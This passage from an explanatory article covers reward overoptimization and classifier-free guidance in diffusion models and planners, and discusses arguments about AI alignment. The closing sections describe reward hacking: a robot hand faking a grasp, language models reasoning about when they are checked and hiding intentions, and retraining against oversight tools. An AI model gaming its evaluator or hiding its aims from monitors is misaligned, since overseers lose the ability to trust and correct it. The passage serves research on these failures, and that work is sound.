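To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold reward reached by best-of-N closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. $\log M$ fit almost as well for that proxy, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, but significantly worse for the two larger ones. Results were similar when they reweighted the answers by an exponential of the proxy reward, as in the tilted distribution.

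Their theory also shows that a proxy's ratings stay trustworthy if it gives each answer its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. The average proxy reward then equals the average gold reward under any policy that relies only on those comparisons, so raising one raises the other. Gains can level off, but optimization can't make the answers worse. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a proxy.

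The newer work explains the early rise with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and adds a rule for data. It still uses a reward model as the ground truth, and it selects among finished answers instead of training a language model on the proxy.

Text generators that use CFG can also fail when the evaluator is right, as in the earlier "hot dog" example, so worse text at a high guidance scale does not by itself show overoptimization.

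### Guidance for plans and actions

A diffusion model can generate plans as well as pictures. It trains on recorded behavior, then produces a plan by denoising a sequence of future states and actions, such as a robot's positions and motor commands. The evaluator is a value function, a network that predicts how much reward the plan will receive. Its gradient steers the plan the way a classifier's gradient steers a picture.

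This kind of planner generates the future states as well as the actions, so guidance can raise the predicted reward by changing how the imagined world behaves. A robot's plan might get a high predicted reward because a door that is actually locked is open in the imagined states. This way of exploiting the value function has no close counterpart in images.

A diffusion policy avoids this by generating only actions, given what the robot currently observes. *ReGuide* (2026) notes that several methods steer such policies with a value function's gradient. As in image guidance, the value function can be made to work on noisy samples or trained only on clean ones. According to *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026), the first option needs extra training, while the second can push the policy toward unrealistic actions unless the steps are cautious. Value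 functions also tend to overrate actions that are missing from the recorded data, and following the gradient can lead the policy straight to those actions.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, used CFG to avoid following the value function's gradient. Let $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ be the recorded policy's probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the extra future reward from taking that action, compared with the policy's average. The target is

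$$\pi_w(a\mid s)\propto\hat\pi(a\mid s)\,f\big(A(s,a)\big)^{1+w}$$

where $f$ is never negative and never decreases as the advantage rises. Under the recorded policy, the average advantage in each state is zero. Under the new policy it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\hat\pi}\big(A,\,f(A)^{1+w}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[f(A)^{1+w}\big]}\ \ge\ 0$$

because a quantity can't have a negative covariance with a nondecreasing function of itself. A policy whose average advantage is at least zero in every state earns at least as much total reward as the original. The result holds at every scale from $w=0$ upward, but it assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from the target.

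In their first set of experiments, Frans and colleagues labeled each recorded action good if its estimated advantage was at least zero, and bad otherwise. They trained one diffusion policy with and without these labels and applied CFG toward "good". Because $f$ is either 0 or 1, raising it to a power changes nothing, and the target is the same at every scale. Increasing the scale still improved performance up to a point, which the theorem can't explain. The gain resembles the result of Chidambaram and colleagues, in which guidance moved samples toward the edge of a class although the tilted distribution stayed the same.

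The CFG policy's results varied by task. It succeeded 50% of the time at placing a square nut on a peg with a simulated robot arm, compared with 16% for the better of two other diffusion-based methods that used the same value function. In one maze with teleporters, it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 38% for the best alternative.

The second set of experiments used no value function. Frans and colleagues trained policies to imitate recorded behavior, both with and without being given a state that the behavior later reached. CFG then favors actions that are more likely when that state is the goal. The table compares goal-directed imitation with CFG at $w=2$. In the two-level version, one policy chooses intermediate goals and another chooses actions to reach them.

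| Simulated task | One level, $w=0$ | One level, $w=2$ | Two levels, $w=0$ | Two levels, $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a large maze | 74% | 77% | 75% | 57% |
| Point in a giant maze | 4% | 30% | 6% | 18% |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 46% | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 8% | 19% | 23% | 64% |
| Moving one cube | 8% | 11% | 26% | 46% |
| Moving two cubes | 3% | 2% | 21% | 42% |
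| Large button puzzle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Average success rose on 17 of the 24 one-level tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on four. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The simulator checks whether the policy reached the goal, so fooling an evaluator can't inflate these figures. That makes them better evidence of real improvement than most automatic measures of image quality. Success generally rose with the scale over the range tested. All of these experiments were run in simulation.

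### Faces and the most face-like image

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace used generated faces in an argument about how hard this is. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, published the article.

Grace was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who had argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving one component out of a description of them could produce a terrible future. If the description left out boredom, for example, the best future it allowed might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that a face also stops looking normal without a nose, yet networks trained on faces don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits had obviously wrong anatomy. Grace argued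 that if AI systems learn human values as well as they learn faces, the remaining errors may be small enough to be harmless. Grace acknowledged that training on a finite number of examples leaves some error, and that a system might only pretend to have the intended values.

Critics answered that the image a network rates as most face-like does not look like a human face. They argued that an AI system that carries out plans would look for the plan with the highest rating, so its evaluator would have to be right about extreme cases as well as ordinary ones. Grace's defenders objected that face generators produce samples that resemble their training data rather than searching for the highest-rated image, and that even the most typical output of one well-known generator is an ordinary face. The critics accepted this description of generators but thought it didn't address their concern, because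 someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most typical one.

Other critics argued that an AI system could have an accurate model of human values and still act on different goals. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied to the whole list of arguments and concluded that existing work already answers some of them, and that the others fail against a slightly different version of the case for AI risk.

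Sampling from a learned distribution differs from maximizing a learned rating, and raising the guidance scale $w$ shifts generation from the first toward the second. The realistic faces correspond to an unconditional generator at $w=0$. As $w$ grows without limit, the distribution concentrates on the images the evaluator rates highest among those the generator can make. The critics' image goes beyond this limit, because it would come from a search over pixels, like that of Nguyen and colleagues, without a generator to restrict the results.

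Results between these extremes partly support both sides. With a good generator, moderate guidance doesn't produce static, which supports Grace's view that learned models can be close enough for practical use. But people clearly preferred GLIDE's pictures with CFG to its ordinary samples, so typical output was not what they wanted. Getting better pictures required some pressure toward a rating, and that pressure eventually exposes the evaluator's errors.

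If a generator produces a sufficiently good plan once in a million attempts, making it produce such plans every time takes at least $\log 10^6$, or 13.8, nats of optimization pressure. The same pressure is enough to reach equally rare plans that the evaluator rates highly by mistake. The disagreement is therefore about whether most of the highest-rated plans at that pressure are good or are the evaluator's mistakes. Neither generating realistic faces nor finding the most face-like image can settle this, because the first applies no pressure and the second applies unlimited pressure.

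### Systems that aim for a high rating

A related argument is against AI designs in which one part of the system proposes plans with the goal of getting a high rating from another part. That goal gives the first part a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator. Advocates of this argument compare two children, one who wants to work hard and one who wants to do whatever their mother would judge to be hard work. The two behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, it finds easier ways to win her approval.

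On this view, a smarter evaluator is not a sufficient defence, because judging a plan is no longer easier than making one when the plan is designed to exploit the evaluator. The argument does not rule out having a person or machine compare a few ordinary options and choose the best. It also does not rule out using ratings in training, as long as the trained system ends up pursuing what the ratings are meant to measure rather than high ratings. One objection is that systems which search harder for highly rated plans may outcompete those that don't.

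Experiments with images and text support part of this. Optimizers exploited evaluators without any intention to deceive, even when Nguyen and colleagues combined several networks. But in Gao's experiments, optimizing against larger proxies did less damage, so better evaluators at least allow more optimization.

Fine-tuned image generators complicate the distinction between training on ratings and aiming for them. After training, these generators no longer use the reward model, and nothing suggests that they want a high reward, yet the exploits remain in their weights. Removing the search for high ratings from the finished system therefore doesn't remove the errors it learned from ratings. However, the argument for the distinction is mainly about much more capable systems that keep finding new exploits, and fixed image generators can't be used to test it.

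### Hidden errors and evaluators as targets

People can see at once that a corgi has turned into a patch of fur, although they more easily overlook subtler exploits such as a missing fish. A flaw in a plan may show only after someone has carried the plan out. People are also much better at recognizing faces than at recognizing good plans, so a network that learns from their judgments of plans will learn their mistakes too. Gao and colleagues list the absence of such mistakes as a limitation of their experiments, since their gold model was correct by definition. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

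A diffusion sampler also has no model of its evaluator. It receives only a gradient or a rating for the current sample, whereas a language model can reason about how its evaluator works and when anyone is checking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can develop into hiding its intentions.

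Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. But they tested only those two sizes. They thought neither model could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

The risk that a system will exploit an evaluator also depends on how developers use the evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, argues that exploitation is more likely if the system is trained on the evaluator's output or understands its own situation. The risk is lower for a tool that only checks the system for hidden goals, as long as the tool's output doesn't affect what the system is optimized for. If developers retrain the system until the tool stops raising alarms, they are optimizing against the tool too.
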